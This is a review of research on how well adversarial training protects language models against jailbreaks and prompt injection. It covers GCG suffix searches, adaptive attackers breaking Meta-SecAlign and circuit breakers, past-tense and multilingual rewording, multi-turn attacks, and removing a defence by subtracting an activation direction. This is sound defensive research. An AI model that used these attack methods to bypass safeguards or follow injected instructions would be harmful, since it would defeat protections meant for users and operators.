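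A model that never changes its answer under user pressure has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, just as a model that refuses every request does. Tests of user pressure therefore need to include cases where the user is right, to measure correction selectivity, the ability to accept correct corrections and reject wrong ones.

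## How much of a trained-against attack family still works?

Training a model against an attack family usually protects it very well against new static attacks from that family, but much less reliably against adaptive attacks, where the attacker can practise on the trained model. In most of the experiments below, new static attacks succeed a few per cent of the time or less. The success rate of adaptive attacks ranges from zero to 100%.

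### A model that must never write "purple"

Most tests of jailbreak defences depend on someone's judgement of what is harmful. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) avoids this by using a rule that a computer can check, under which an output is unsafe if it contains "purple" or "Purple" and safe otherwise. A filter that searched for the word would enforce this rule perfectly, so any failure comes from the training rather than the definition.

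The researchers generated 3,552 questions containing the word "purple", such as which NBA team wears purple, and kept 285 for testing. They used three 7-billion-parameter models: Llama-IT (a version of the first Llama tuned to follow instructions), Vicuna and Llama-2-chat. At first the models avoided the word on only 11% to 15% of the test questions. The researchers then trained them with direct preference optimisation, using answers that avoid the word as the preferred responses and answers that use it as the rejected ones. After that, all three models avoided the word on every test question.

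The researchers then used GCG, the suffix search described earlier, to search for a single string of tokens that would make the model begin its answer with "Purple" on ten training questions. When they added such strings to the test questions, the defence rate (the share of questions on which the model avoids the word) fell to 3.5% or less. They therefore trained the models again, this time to resist suffixes. They optimised ten suffixes (twenty, according to the paper's appendix), attached one at random to half of the training questions, and left the other half unchanged.

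One test of the newly trained model used ten new suffixes that GCG had optimised against the model from before this last round of training. The other ran GCG again, directly on the newly trained model.

| Model | Defence rate, new suffixes made against the earlier model | Defence rate, suffixes made against the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-IT | 100% | 8.7% |
| Vicuna | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-2-chat | 100% | 7.7%, and only without the chat template |

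The middle column is weaker evidence of generalisation than it looks. The models had never seen those ten suffixes, but the same search had produced them against the same model as the training suffixes, so the two sets probably had a lot in common. Once GCG could search against the trained model, it found a string that made Llama-IT write the word on 91% of the test questions, and Vicuna on all of them. Both tests used the same attack family, questions and rule for success, and differed only in the target of the search and the effort put into it.

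On Llama-IT, the GCG attack became harder after adversarial training. It had needed a suffix of 100 tokens and about 500 steps, but now needed 300 tokens and 2,300 steps, roughly 14 times the computation counting only suffix tokens. On Vicuna, the suffix stayed at 100 tokens and the search fell from 1,000 steps to 500. These comparisons are rough, because the figures from before training are averages over thirty suffixes, while those from after training describe the best suffix found. Kim and colleagues spent an average of 12 hours on one A100 GPU per suffix.

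Llama-2-chat resisted better. A chat model normally receives its input inside a template, a set of markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. With the template in place, neither GCG nor hand-written prompts got the trained model to write the forbidden word. At best they produced odd capitalisation such as "PUrPLe", which most readers would count as the word but which doesn't count under the rule. The 7.7% in the table comes from a suffix optimised with the template removed. Anyone running their own copy of the model can remove the template, but the user of a chat service normally can't, so this resistance could matter in practice.

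Adversarial training also made the models worse at avoiding the forbidden word when the researchers translated the questions into French, where the word became "violet". After the first round of training, the three models avoided it on more than 98% of the French questions. After training on suffixes, Llama-IT avoided it on 68%, Llama-2-chat on 73% and Vicuna on 25%, which was about Vicuna's rate before any training. These drops occurred even though half of the questions in the last round had no suffix.

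### Human attackers and an injury classifier

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) measured residual vulnerability by how long people took to find a failure. The team, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, studied a system that continues stories. One model proposes the next sentence, and a classifier with 304 million parameters estimates how likely it is to describe a character being injured. The system discards the sentence if the estimate exceeds a threshold. A failure is an injury that the classifier lets through. The team chose this task as a harmless stand-in for settings where a single failure would be catastrophic.

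After training a first classifier on passages from fan fiction, the team attacked and retrained it in three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote injuries that the classifier missed, with its score on the screen as they typed.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased those examples, and the team kept the paraphrases that also got past the classifier.
3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the score.

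The team trained each new classifier on all the examples collected so far. It removed an ordinary passage for each adversarial one it added, so every training set had 166,210 passages. Extra training data therefore can't explain the differences between classifiers.

With the tool, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the first classifier and 26 minutes in the last. Without it, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44, though the second figure is uncertain (95% interval: 31 to 67). Training therefore roughly doubled the time needed, but a contractor with the tool could still find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day.

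Ziegler and colleagues also tested each classifier on the attacks written against the others. The last classifier caught most of the examples that had fooled earlier ones, but the examples that fooled it worked nearly as well on the earlier classifiers. Training had fixed the weaknesses contractors had already found, and the contractors then found others that had been there from the start.

The new failures did seem milder. One researcher rated the severity of ten failures for each classifier, without knowing which classifier they came from, and the ratings fell as training went on. For example, a passage that fooled the first classifier mentions the loss of a hand, while one that fooled the last only implies that a character's father has died. But team members who attacked the classifiers with the same tool constructed more blatant examples, so the mildness may reflect the contractors' habits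 more than the classifier.

The training made no visible difference on ordinary text. In a fresh sample of about 100,000 passages, 2,447 contained injuries, and the first and last classifiers each missed two of these, a failure rate of less than 0.1%. But the threshold was so strict that the classifiers also rejected about a quarter of the harmless passages. With so few misses, the test could not have detected a modest improvement.

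### Published defences under adaptive attack

Defences that developers have released for use show the same pattern. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) attacked 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. Three of them rely on training: StruQ, circuit breakers and Meta-SecAlign.

Meta-SecAlign is a successor to SecAlign that keeps its loss function but changes the training examples. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found that SecAlign models had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, even the user's, so they put about half of the simulated injections at the start of the data. They also had the model generate both the preferred and the rejected responses before this training, so that it would not have to learn another model's style.

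The training made static attacks much less successful. In the 70-billion-parameter version, ASR (here the share of test cases in which the injection works) fell from 95.7% to 0.5% on AlpacaFarm, a set of ordinary instructions. It fell from 14.7% to 1.9% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools such as email and Slack and the injections are in the text it reads. The training data contained only general instructions and nothing like AgentDojo, so the protection carried over to a new kind of task.

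Two later papers suggest that even the static figures can overstate how well the training works. *Heads of Security* (2026) re-examines an ASR of 0.5% on InjecAgent, another benchmark for tool use. In its reproduction, the trained model broke the required output format in 90% to 95% of cases, and a malformed output can't carry out the attacker's command. With a different format and selection of cases, ASR was 5%, compared with 16% for the untrained model. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) reports that the 70-billion-parameter model followed none of the injections meant to take effect immediately, while the untrained model followed 18.7%. But 11.8% of attacks succeeded when the injection told the model to wait for a later message from the user. The single-turn training examples did not include this situation, in which the injection is already in the conversation history and the new message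 comes from a trusted user.

Nasr and colleagues used two automated attackers on the trained defences. In one, a language model proposes an attack, sees the response and a score, and revises the attack over five rounds, while reinforcement learning updates the attacking model across many such sessions. In the other, a language model keeps a collection of earlier attempts and repeatedly modifies the promising ones. Their results were as follows:

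- **StruQ** failed in every case tested when the trained attacker tried to make it output a fixed phrase.
- **Circuit breakers** had done well against embedding attacks in their developers' own tests. The trained attacker, which wrote ordinary text, got harmful answers to 100% of the HarmBench requests.
- **Meta-SecAlign** had reported an ASR of 2% on AgentDojo's static attacks. The search attacker reached 96% on 80 cases from the same benchmark.

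In the developers' own test, AgentDojo's ready-made, static attacks worked on the *untrained* model only 14.7% of the time. The adaptive attack succeeded far more often than that on the trained model, although the two tests used different selections of cases. A developer who had seen only the static figures would have had a poor idea of the risk both before and after training.

These experiments test a single attack family less cleanly than the Purple Problem does. Most of the successful attacks on the two injection defences posed as messages from the system, whereas nine in ten of Meta-SecAlign's training attacks simply insert an unrelated instruction. If strategy defines a family, the attackers changed family as well as adapting. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers ample computation to find out whether each defence could be broken at all, so their figures can't show how much extra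 work the training made for attackers.

### Do later defences hold up better?

Nasr and colleagues blame fixed attack sets for these failures. They point out that in image recognition, training has produced meaningful robustness only where it optimises new attacks as it goes, and only against the kind of attack it used. *SecPO* (2026) applies this idea to prompt injection. Its training adapts injections to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then reuses them to train a much larger Qwen model. The paper reports substantially better security than Meta-SecAlign under adaptive attack. The larger model averaged 89.1% on six ordinary benchmarks, compared with 88.9% without any defence. But SecPO also uses a different loss function from Meta-SecAlign, so it's unclear how much of the security improvement comes from training on adaptive attacks.

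In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) tested activation consistency training on five models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Each training example pairs a clean prompt with a wrapped one. For jailbreaks, the clean prompt is a plain harmful request and the wrapped prompt is a disguised version of it. For injections, the wrapped prompt is the clean prompt with an injected instruction added.

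The two prompts in a pair end with the same few tokens, typically about six, which close the user's turn and open the model's. Training makes the model's activations at those tokens the same for both prompts, by minimising

$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\bigl\|\,h_{\mathrm{new}}(\mathrm{wrapped})_{\ell,t}-h_{\mathrm{old}}(\mathrm{clean})_{\ell,t}\,\bigr\|^2$$

Here $h_{\mathrm{new}}$ stands for the activations of the model in training and $h_{\mathrm{old}}$ for those of a frozen copy. The sums run over every layer $\ell$ and every shared final token $t$. If the original model refuses the plain request, the trained model should begin its answer to the disguised version with nearly the same activations, and so refuse the disguised version too. A second loss keeps the trained model's activations on harmless prompts close to the original model's.

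For the adaptive test, Shah and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each version of each model, including the untrained ones. The tests by Nasr and colleagues lack this control. The attacker succeeds on an injection item if any of eight attempts makes the response begin with a preset word, and on a jailbreak item if any of forty attempts produces a harmful answer. The static columns give the rate for single attempts. In each cell, the first figure is for the untrained model and the second is for the trained one.

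| Model | Injection, static | Injection, adaptive | Jailbreak, static | Jailbreak, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.7% → 0.2% | 100% → 63.0% | 63.2% → 2.4% | 100% → 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.8% → 0.7% | 96.3% → 59.3% | 62.6% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 90.6% → 34.2% | 90.9% → 49.5% | 30.0% → 1.0% | 97% → 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.3% → 39.3% | 100% → 37.0% | 12.2% → 4.5% | 94% → 1% |
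| Gemma-4-E4B | 76.9% → 2.0% | 100% → 96.3% | 73.5% → 11.2% | 88% → 33% |

For injections, the training lowered the adaptive attack success rate by 37 to 63 percentage points on four of the five models. It barely lowered Gemma's, even though Gemma's static rate was only 2%. The larger number of tries in adaptive attacks explains little of the gap between static and adaptive rates. On Qwen3-8B, eight independent tries with a 0.7% chance each would succeed at least once on only about 5% of items, far below the adaptive rate of 59.3%.

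The training that produced the best adaptive result on injections also lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on a set of simple classification tasks with no attack present, from 88.8% to 72.1%. Under attack, the trained model obeyed the attacker less often, but the share of items on which at least one of its eight responses both resisted the injection and did the user's task stayed at 39.8%.

The jailbreak results are much stronger. They are also a better test of a single attack family, because the training prompts came from PAIR, the prompt-rewriting attack, and the adaptive attacker also started from PAIR examples. On three models, the attacker succeeded on at most one of 100 requests. This is the clearest case here of a defence holding against an adaptive attack from the family it was trained on.

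These results warrant some caution. The jailbreak attacker learned from about 1,800 attempts per model, compared with about 19,200 for the injection attacker, so a longer search might have found more working jailbreaks. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, also fell by three to eight points, and the test doesn't measure over-refusal.

Shah and colleagues compared activation consistency training with a simpler method that trains the model to give the same written response to both prompts. On Qwen3-8B, the two looked almost equally good against static injections, which succeeded 0.7% and 2.5% of the time. Adaptive attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against the simpler method, barely less often than with no training, and 59.3% of the time against activation consistency training.

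### Is it enough to make attacks more expensive?

A defence that a determined attacker can break may still be worth having, because most people who try a jailbreak or plant an injection have limited time and skill, and many will give up if ready-made attacks fail. *PISmith* (2026) offers some support for this. On the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, static attacks rarely worked across 13 benchmarks, and three methods that search for a better prompt without training an attacker succeeded on only 11%, 16% and 21% of items on average. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against the defences that did best on static tests, including Meta-SecAlign. That rate is high, but well below the 96% that Nasr and colleagues reached with a stronger search.

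The extra work of finding an attack protects a model more if the attacker has to repeat it every time. Redwood's contractors had to find each failure separately, so doubling the time each one took halved the number they could produce. But in the Purple Problem, a search of twelve GPU-hours found a single suffix that worked on nearly every test question, including questions not used in the search. An attacker who can share or reuse such a suffix has to search only once, so even a fourteenfold increase in the work is small when spread over thousands of uses.

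Attacks also tend to take less effort after a model's release, while the model stays the same. PISmith trains an attacker against Meta-SecAlign that beats an earlier trained attacker, which had succeeded on 48% of items with one try and 70% with ten. The new attacker also uses fewer queries in total than the weaker search methods. *Claudini* (2026) describes suffix-search algorithms that AI agents devised while working on other models. On the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign, the best of them reached a 100% success rate, against 82% for the best existing algorithm with tuned settings. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours should not count as secure in the way cryptography is, since breaking cryptography would need more computation than anyone has. That is the right standard for high-stakes uses, but for a shopping assistant, making attacks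 take ten times as much effort may well be enough.

Another objection is that researchers often assume white-box access, meaning the attacker can see the model's weights and compute gradients, which users of a commercial service can't do. This is a fair criticism of the Purple Problem, especially the Llama-2-chat result, but it doesn't apply to the attacks on the other defences. The search attack that reached 96% on Meta-SecAlign worked from the model's visible behaviour, and so did the attackers that Shah and colleagues trained. These attackers needed a great many tries, though, and a company that runs its own model can limit them, or notice an account that sends thousands of near-identical injections.

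If a target uses a model with published weights, such as Chen and colleagues' Meta-SecAlign, an attacker can practise on the same model unnoticed and then plant only the finished injection. White-box access can also make a defence easy to remove. Shah and colleagues found that their training had shifted Qwen3-8B's activations in roughly a single direction, and that subtracting a large enough multiple of that direction made the trained model comply with most jailbreaks. For a closed model, attacks that use only its outputs are a more realistic test, though Kim and colleagues note that suffixes optimised on open models have also worked on ChatGPT.

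## Does training against some attacks protect against others?

Training against one set of attacks often protects a model against other attacks that work the same way, even if their wording is new. It protects much less against attacks that use a different channel, such as character encoding, or that spread a request over several conversation turns. The evidence comes from a few controlled experiments on small models and many tests of finished models whose developers haven't published their training data.

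### One attack in training, many in testing

Mazeika and colleagues trained the model R2D2 against one attack, a suffix search called GCG, and then tested it with 15 attacks. They compared it with Zephyr 7B, a chat model built from the same base model but without this training. The attack success rate (ASR) below is the share of test cases in which the model produces the requested harmful content. The figures are from early 2024, and both models are now well out of date.

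| Attack | How it works | ASR on Zephyr 7B | ASR on R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (used in training) | Searches for a string of tokens | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| AutoPrompt | Searches for a string of tokens | 60.5% | 5.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Reuses prompts that people wrote | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| AutoDAN | Evolves readable prompts from handwritten ones | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| PAP | Tries to persuade the model | 32.9% | 24.3% |
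| PAIR | Has a second model rewrite the prompt after each failure | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP | Like PAIR, but explores several rewrites at once | 66.5% | 60.8% |

R2D2 resisted every attack better than Zephyr did. The improvement was very large against the other token search and quite large against ready-made jailbreaks, but small against attacks in which another model keeps rewriting the request in ordinary language.

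R2D2 learned to refuse ordinary harmful requests as well as to resist suffixes, so some of its improvement probably did not come from training on attacks. HarmBench includes 200 self-contained harmful requests. When Mazeika and colleagues made these requests without using an attack, Zephyr complied with 83% of them and R2D2 with 1%. A model trained only to refuse plain requests might also have done better than Zephyr against many of the attacks, but the study did not test one.

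R2D2's protection was narrow. On the same 200 requests, the model almost always refused the plain versions, and GCG, the attack it had trained against, never succeeded. But PAIR and TAP, which rewrite the requests, succeeded on 57.5% and 76.5% of them.

### A controlled test with held-out families

Khan and P's study of Laya, the option-picking model described earlier, has the kind of control that the R2D2 comparison lacks. In this part of the study, the researchers started each model from the released version of Laya and trained it on the same 2,818 examples plus 761 extra ones. The extra examples were unchanged copies of existing ones for the control, and the same copies with attacks added for the other models. Differences between the models therefore come from the attacks or from chance, which can't be ruled out because the researchers trained each model only once.

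The training attacks came from four families: commands to choose a given option, bare labels that name it, character noise such as typos and look-alike letters, and neutral boilerplate such as a notice about a mailing address. Khan and P trained one model on all four families and four others on one family each. They kept nine more families for testing.

The table compares the control with the model trained on all four families. For most attacks, ASR is the share of items on which the model picks the attacker's option. For the last row, it is the share on which the model no longer gives the right answer. The rates cover only items that both models get right without an attack.

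| Attacks | In training? | ASR on control | ASR after training on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands and bare labels | Yes | 20.0% | 0.4% |
| New commands, imitation model replies, authority claims | No | 33.4% | 3.4% |
| Disguised commands, and floods of sentences that name an option | No | 15.1% | 6.6% |
| Edited option descriptions and decoy options | No | 5.0% | 2.9% |
| Hidden or look-alike characters, and new boilerplate | No | 25.4% | 20.2% |

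Training on commands alone, the case described earlier, protected against held-out attacks made of sentences as well as training on all four families did. This contradicted Khan and P's prediction that training on one family would help against that family and little else. Even training on neutral boilerplate, which contains no instruction, lowered the success of these attacks by 15.8 points. The model may have partly learned to treat any added text as irrelevant to the answer.

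Failure to generalise only partly explains the poor result on characters. Training on character noise alone lowered the success of that same family of attacks by just 5.8 points, so the model had learned little that could carry over. A model can learn to ignore a stray sentence in a customer's message, but character edits damage the message itself, which it has to read. Inserting invisible characters, for example, breaks familiar words into many unfamiliar tokens. In an earlier fine-tuned version of Laya, the loss of right answers across 16 such edits rose almost in step with the number of tokens (a rank correlation of 0.96).

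A filter in front of the model can stop character tricks better than training did. The researchers wrote one that converts unusual characters to ordinary ones and deletes invisible ones. On the earlier version of Laya, it cut the success rate of the held-out character tricks from 34.9% to 1.5%. But they wrote this filter knowing which families they would test, so they don't treat the result as a held-out one. They wrote another filter using only the four training families and froze it before testing. It cut the success rate of the character tricks only to 23.7%. It cut the success rate of the commands and labels it was written to stop by 72%, but that of the held-out sentences by only 27%. A defence can therefore look much more general than it is when its designers know the test attacks, even if nobody trains on them.

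The averages also understate the danger from an attacker who can choose among attacks. Khan and P simulated an attacker who sees the model's output probabilities and uses whichever of 34 held-out strings works best on each item. Against the model trained on all four families, the average string succeeded on 5% of items, the best of five randomly chosen strings on 15%, the best of ten on 26%, and the best of all 34 on 58%. Against the earlier version of Laya, which had seen only 109 written injections in training, the average string succeeded on 23% and the best of 34 on 87%. From the earlier model to the newer one, the success rate fell by about three-quarters for the average string but by only a third for the best of 34. An attacker who optimised new strings instead of choosing from existing ones might do better still.

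The experiment is good evidence that protection can carry over very unevenly, but its percentages are a poor guide to the rates to expect from chat models. Laya writes no text, so it can't refuse a request or be drawn into a conversation. The study is also limited because language models wrote and labelled all the test items, and every version of Laya uses the same underlying network.

### Asking about the past

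Chat models can fail to generalise over much smaller changes. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did such things in the past. They tried 20 rewordings of each request and counted the attack as successful if any rewording produced a harmful answer.

With GPT-4 as the judge, the success rate on GPT-4o rose from 1% for direct requests to 88% with repeated tries at rewording them. Repeated tries explain only part of this increase, since a single rewording succeeded on 57% of requests. The rate rose from 0% to 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 0% to 27% on Llama 3 8B, and from 23% to 98% on R2D2. A second judge, Llama 3 70B, gave lower rates after rewording, including 65% for GPT-4o and 56% for R2D2. Developers have since replaced all the tested models.

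Progress against one attack did not mean progress against the other. The researchers also tested GCG suffixes optimised on the open model Vicuna. According to the Llama judge, the suffixes succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to the newer GPT-4o. Past-tense rewording succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% of requests to GPT-4o.

Nobody knows exactly why the past tense worked so well. Rewording requests in the future tense was less effective, with success rates of 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that training data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events than about past ones, or that models may treat questions about the past as harmless history, but they did not test either explanation.

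To test whether training could fix the problem, the researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 of the requests. The training data also included ordinary conversations. They then attacked the model with past-tense rewordings of the other 50 requests. Over-refusal in the table is the share of 100 harmless requests on similar topics that the model refused.

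| Share of rewordings in the training data | ASR within 20 tries | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The training protected the model against new requests as long as they used the same trick. But the versions of the model that blocked nearly all the attacks also refused many more harmless questions. The researchers think more data would improve this trade-off. They also used the same rewording method before and after training, so the table doesn't show how the model would do against an attacker who adapted to the training.

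*PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) applies past-tense rewording to image generators and reports success rates of 83% on Google's Nano Banana Pro, 67% on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 100% on the open model SDXL. The attack also adds historical detail when the model refuses and asks for more extreme content when it complies. The figures are hard to interpret, because one of the paper's tables gives 65.9% rather than 100% for this adaptive attack on SDXL, and 37.5% for past-tense rewording without adaptation. The study suggests that the weakness extends to image generators, but it doesn't show how current chat models respond to past-tense questions.

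### Translation and encodings

Translating a harmful request was another simple change that used to work. A 2023 study got harmful responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo to 83% of requests in Kiswahili, according to *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026). Marx and Dunaiski repeated the attack in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu on seven commercial models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful responses more than 10% of the time (17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili).

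Marx and Dunaiski used only 47 requests, chosen because they translated well by machine, so the individual rates are uncertain. The fall from 83% is still too large for sampling error to explain. The cause is less clear, because the developers haven't said whether they trained on translated attacks. Refusals learned in English may have carried over as the models became better at other languages. But in the Purple Problem experiment, training on suffixes made three small models worse at following their rule in French, so this kind of transfer can't be assumed.

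Ready-made disguises, such as ciphers, requests split into pieces and role-play templates, now rarely work on the strongest models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested six of them on recent Anthropic models. They succeeded in 0.17% of about 47,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. By the same measure, TAP succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 5.0% of requests to Fable 5.

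All these rates are far below R2D2's, but the static attacks are again much weaker than the one that rewrites the request after refusals. Persuasion is less predictable. A single persuasive rewording succeeded on 3.0% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 0.4% to Fable 5, but 7.6% to the newer Fable 5.1. Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, which may explain some of the difference.

The near-zero rates for encodings are consistent with the results on Laya. The character edits damaged text that Laya needed for its task, whereas a cipher hides a request that a chat model should refuse. Anthropic may also have trained on these same encodings. Training on other attacks may not be enough to protect a model against an unfamiliar encoding, but a developer may still be able to fix that weakness.

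### Several turns

Developers train and test many defences on single prompts, but a real attacker can hold a conversation. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of defences against attacks of this kind. The team hired experienced human attackers to try 240 HarmBench requests on four defended versions of Llama 3 8B. The defences included circuit breakers and latent adversarial training, both described earlier. The team left out R2D2 and other defences optimised against one particular attack.

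Each person had up to 30 minutes per request and could use only a chat window. If the first person got a partial answer, a second tried again from scratch, and a third could do so if a reviewer rejected an apparent success. A jailbreak counted only if both a human reviewer and GPT-4o approved it. The researchers also ran six automated single-turn attacks on the three open defences, and counted a request as broken if any of them succeeded.

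The human attackers beat the six automated attacks combined by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points. On the fourth defence, a closed model called Cygnet, they succeeded on 70.4% of requests, although its developers had reported a 0% success rate for the automated attacks they tried. Successful attacks took 12.6 to 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

The human and automated attacks differed in several ways. The people could send as many messages as they liked in the time they had, and about 92% of their successful jailbreaks took more than one message. Nobody tested how well the same people would have done with only one. Li and colleagues warn against comparing the human and automated results one-to-one.

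Later papers disagree about how much the turns themselves matter. *MultiBreak* (2026) compares single prompts with conversations that pursue the same harmful goals, and finds that success on one attempt rises with the number of turns. But the single prompts were written with a different method, so differences in quality may explain some of the gap. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on safety training, cites evidence that varying a single-turn attack recovers much of the advantage of a conversation. This makes sense because each new turn also gives the attacker another try.

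Jailbreak conversations written for one model can work on others without adaptation. Li and colleagues published 537 of their successful jailbreaks, and Marx and Dunaiski replayed 55 of them on the seven commercial models that had mostly resisted translated single prompts. The share of harmful responses ranged from 52.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku to 83.6% on GPT-4o mini in English, and from 60.0% to 78.2% in Afrikaans. These conversations were stronger than average attacks because they had all succeeded before. But people had written them for defended versions of a small open model, and they still worked on larger models from other developers.

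Newer models resist multi-turn attacks better, though not uniformly. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared five automated multi-turn attacks on 159 HarmBench requests in *MT-JailBench*. They limited each attack to ten interactions with the model and counted a success only when three judges agreed.

| Attack | ASR on GPT-4o | ASR on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 67.3% | 18.3% |
| XTeaming | 59.8% | 25.2% |
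| CoA | 44.7% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 19.5% | 10.7% |
| FITD | 17.6% | 7.6% |

Crescendo moves gradually from an innocent question towards the harmful one, and XTeaming uses several models to plan and revise the conversation. Both base each message on the target model's last reply, whereas the other three use messages planned in advance. XTeaming's rate on GPT-5 rose to 37.7% when it was allowed up to 50 interactions. OpenAI's service also uses safety classifiers, so the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5 may not come from training alone.

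*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) found even larger differences between developers. Its automated attack, which explores many branches of a conversation, succeeded on all 100 requests against the Gemma 3, Mistral and DeepSeek models tested. Against the most resistant models, the attack used between 130 and 240 queries per request. Conversational attacks therefore don't get around every model's safety training, but good resistance to single prompts is poor evidence that a model will resist attacks spread over a conversation.

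Some evidence suggests that training carries over better in the opposite direction, from conversations to single prompts. *MUSE* (2025) trained models on multi-turn attacks but no single-turn ones, and single-turn attacks still succeeded less often. On Llama 3 8B, the success rate of a multilingual attack fell from 80.0% to 42.5%, although it changed little on Qwen2.5-7B. *TRACE: Trajectory Aware Reasoning for Multi-Turn Adversarial Conversation Evaluation* (2026) trains models to reason about the whole conversation, and reports that the protection also held against a strong attacker limited to one turn. This is perhaps unsurprising, since a single prompt is a one-turn conversation. A developer choosing between the two kinds of training data should probably favour conversations, but the multilingual attack's remaining 42.5% success rate on Llama 3 8B is a reason to test single-turn attacks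 as well.

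## Why does training on more attacks not close the gap?

Researchers have proposed several causes, and more than one probably contributes. A training set covers only a small part of what people can write, and the automated attackers used to fill it tend to repeat a few tricks. Training may also change how a model begins its replies more than it changes what the model can produce. Training harder against attacks also makes models refuse more legitimate requests, which limits how far developers can take it.

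### Risk on the training set and risk over all language

The formula for adversarial training averages a worst-case loss over examples from some distribution. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that developers have worked hard on the worst case and neglected the average. Let $\ell(x,y;\theta)$ be the largest loss an attack can cause by slightly changing the prompt $x$, where $y$ is a harmful response. The population risk is the average of this loss over $q$, the distribution of such prompts and responses in natural language. The empirical risk is the average over the $n$ pairs in the training set:

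$$R_{\mathrm{pop}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\bigl[\ell(x,y;\theta)\bigr],\qquad R_{\mathrm{emp}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta)$$

The developer wants the first to be low but can only compute the second. The two are related by

$$R_{\mathrm{pop}}=R_{\mathrm{emp}}+\bigl(R_{\mathrm{pop}}-R_{\mathrm{emp}}\bigr)$$

Training lowers the first term on the right. The term in brackets is the coverage gap. It would shrink reliably as $n$ grows if the pairs were independent random draws from $q$, but nobody can draw harmful prompts at random from all of language. A thousand rewordings of one prompt raise $n$ but leave the gap nearly unchanged. Using a stronger attack during training doesn't help much either, because it only searches more thoroughly near the prompts already in the set. Past-tense and translated requests are ordinary sentences that such a search may never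 reach.

Hu and colleagues' remedy, distributional adversarial training (DAT), works backwards from harmful answers to prompts. It uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage and so can write a prompt to fit a given response. The method has four steps:

1. The developer takes 100 harmful behaviours from HarmBench and, for each, a response that complies.
2. The diffusion model writes 1,000 prompts that could plausibly come before that response.
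3. The developer tries these prompts on the model to be hardened and keeps the 16 that produce the most harmful answers, or 1,600 prompts in all.
4. The model trains on these prompts with the embedding attacks of continuous adversarial training, while a penalty keeps its responses to ordinary conversations close to the original ones.

A short proof supports the idea. Let $p(\cdot\mid y)$ be the diffusion model's distribution of prompts for the response $y$. The total variation distance, TV, between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of prompts. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If a quantity always lies between $-M$ and $M$, its averages under two distributions differ by at most $2M$ times their distance. Applying this to the loss and averaging over harmful responses gives

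$$\bigl|R_{\mathrm{pop}}-R_{\mathrm{diff}}\bigr|\le 2M\varepsilon \quad\text{if}\quad \mathbb{E}_{y}\bigl[\mathrm{TV}\bigl(q(\cdot\mid y),\,p(\cdot\mid y)\bigr)\bigr]\le\varepsilon$$

where $R_{\mathrm{diff}}$ is the risk on prompts from the diffusion model.

The bound is correct but offers little assurance in practice. It assumes that the diffusion model imitates natural prompts closely, but Hu and colleagues do not measure $\varepsilon$. Two risks between $-M$ and $M$ can differ by at most $2M$, so the bound is uninformative unless $\varepsilon$ is well below 1. It also covers everything the diffusion model might generate, whereas the training used a small, filtered sample. Even a low population risk would only mean that natural prompts rarely work as attacks, and an attacker can search for the ones that do.

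Hu and colleagues tested the method on 100 harmful requests that were not in the training data. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on Llama 3 8B, here the share of requests for which an attack produces a harmful answer. "Random edits" scrambles letters and capitals in 1,000 ways, "plain request" repeats the unmodified request 1,000 times, and "diffusion prompts" uses 1,024 prompts written by the diffusion model.

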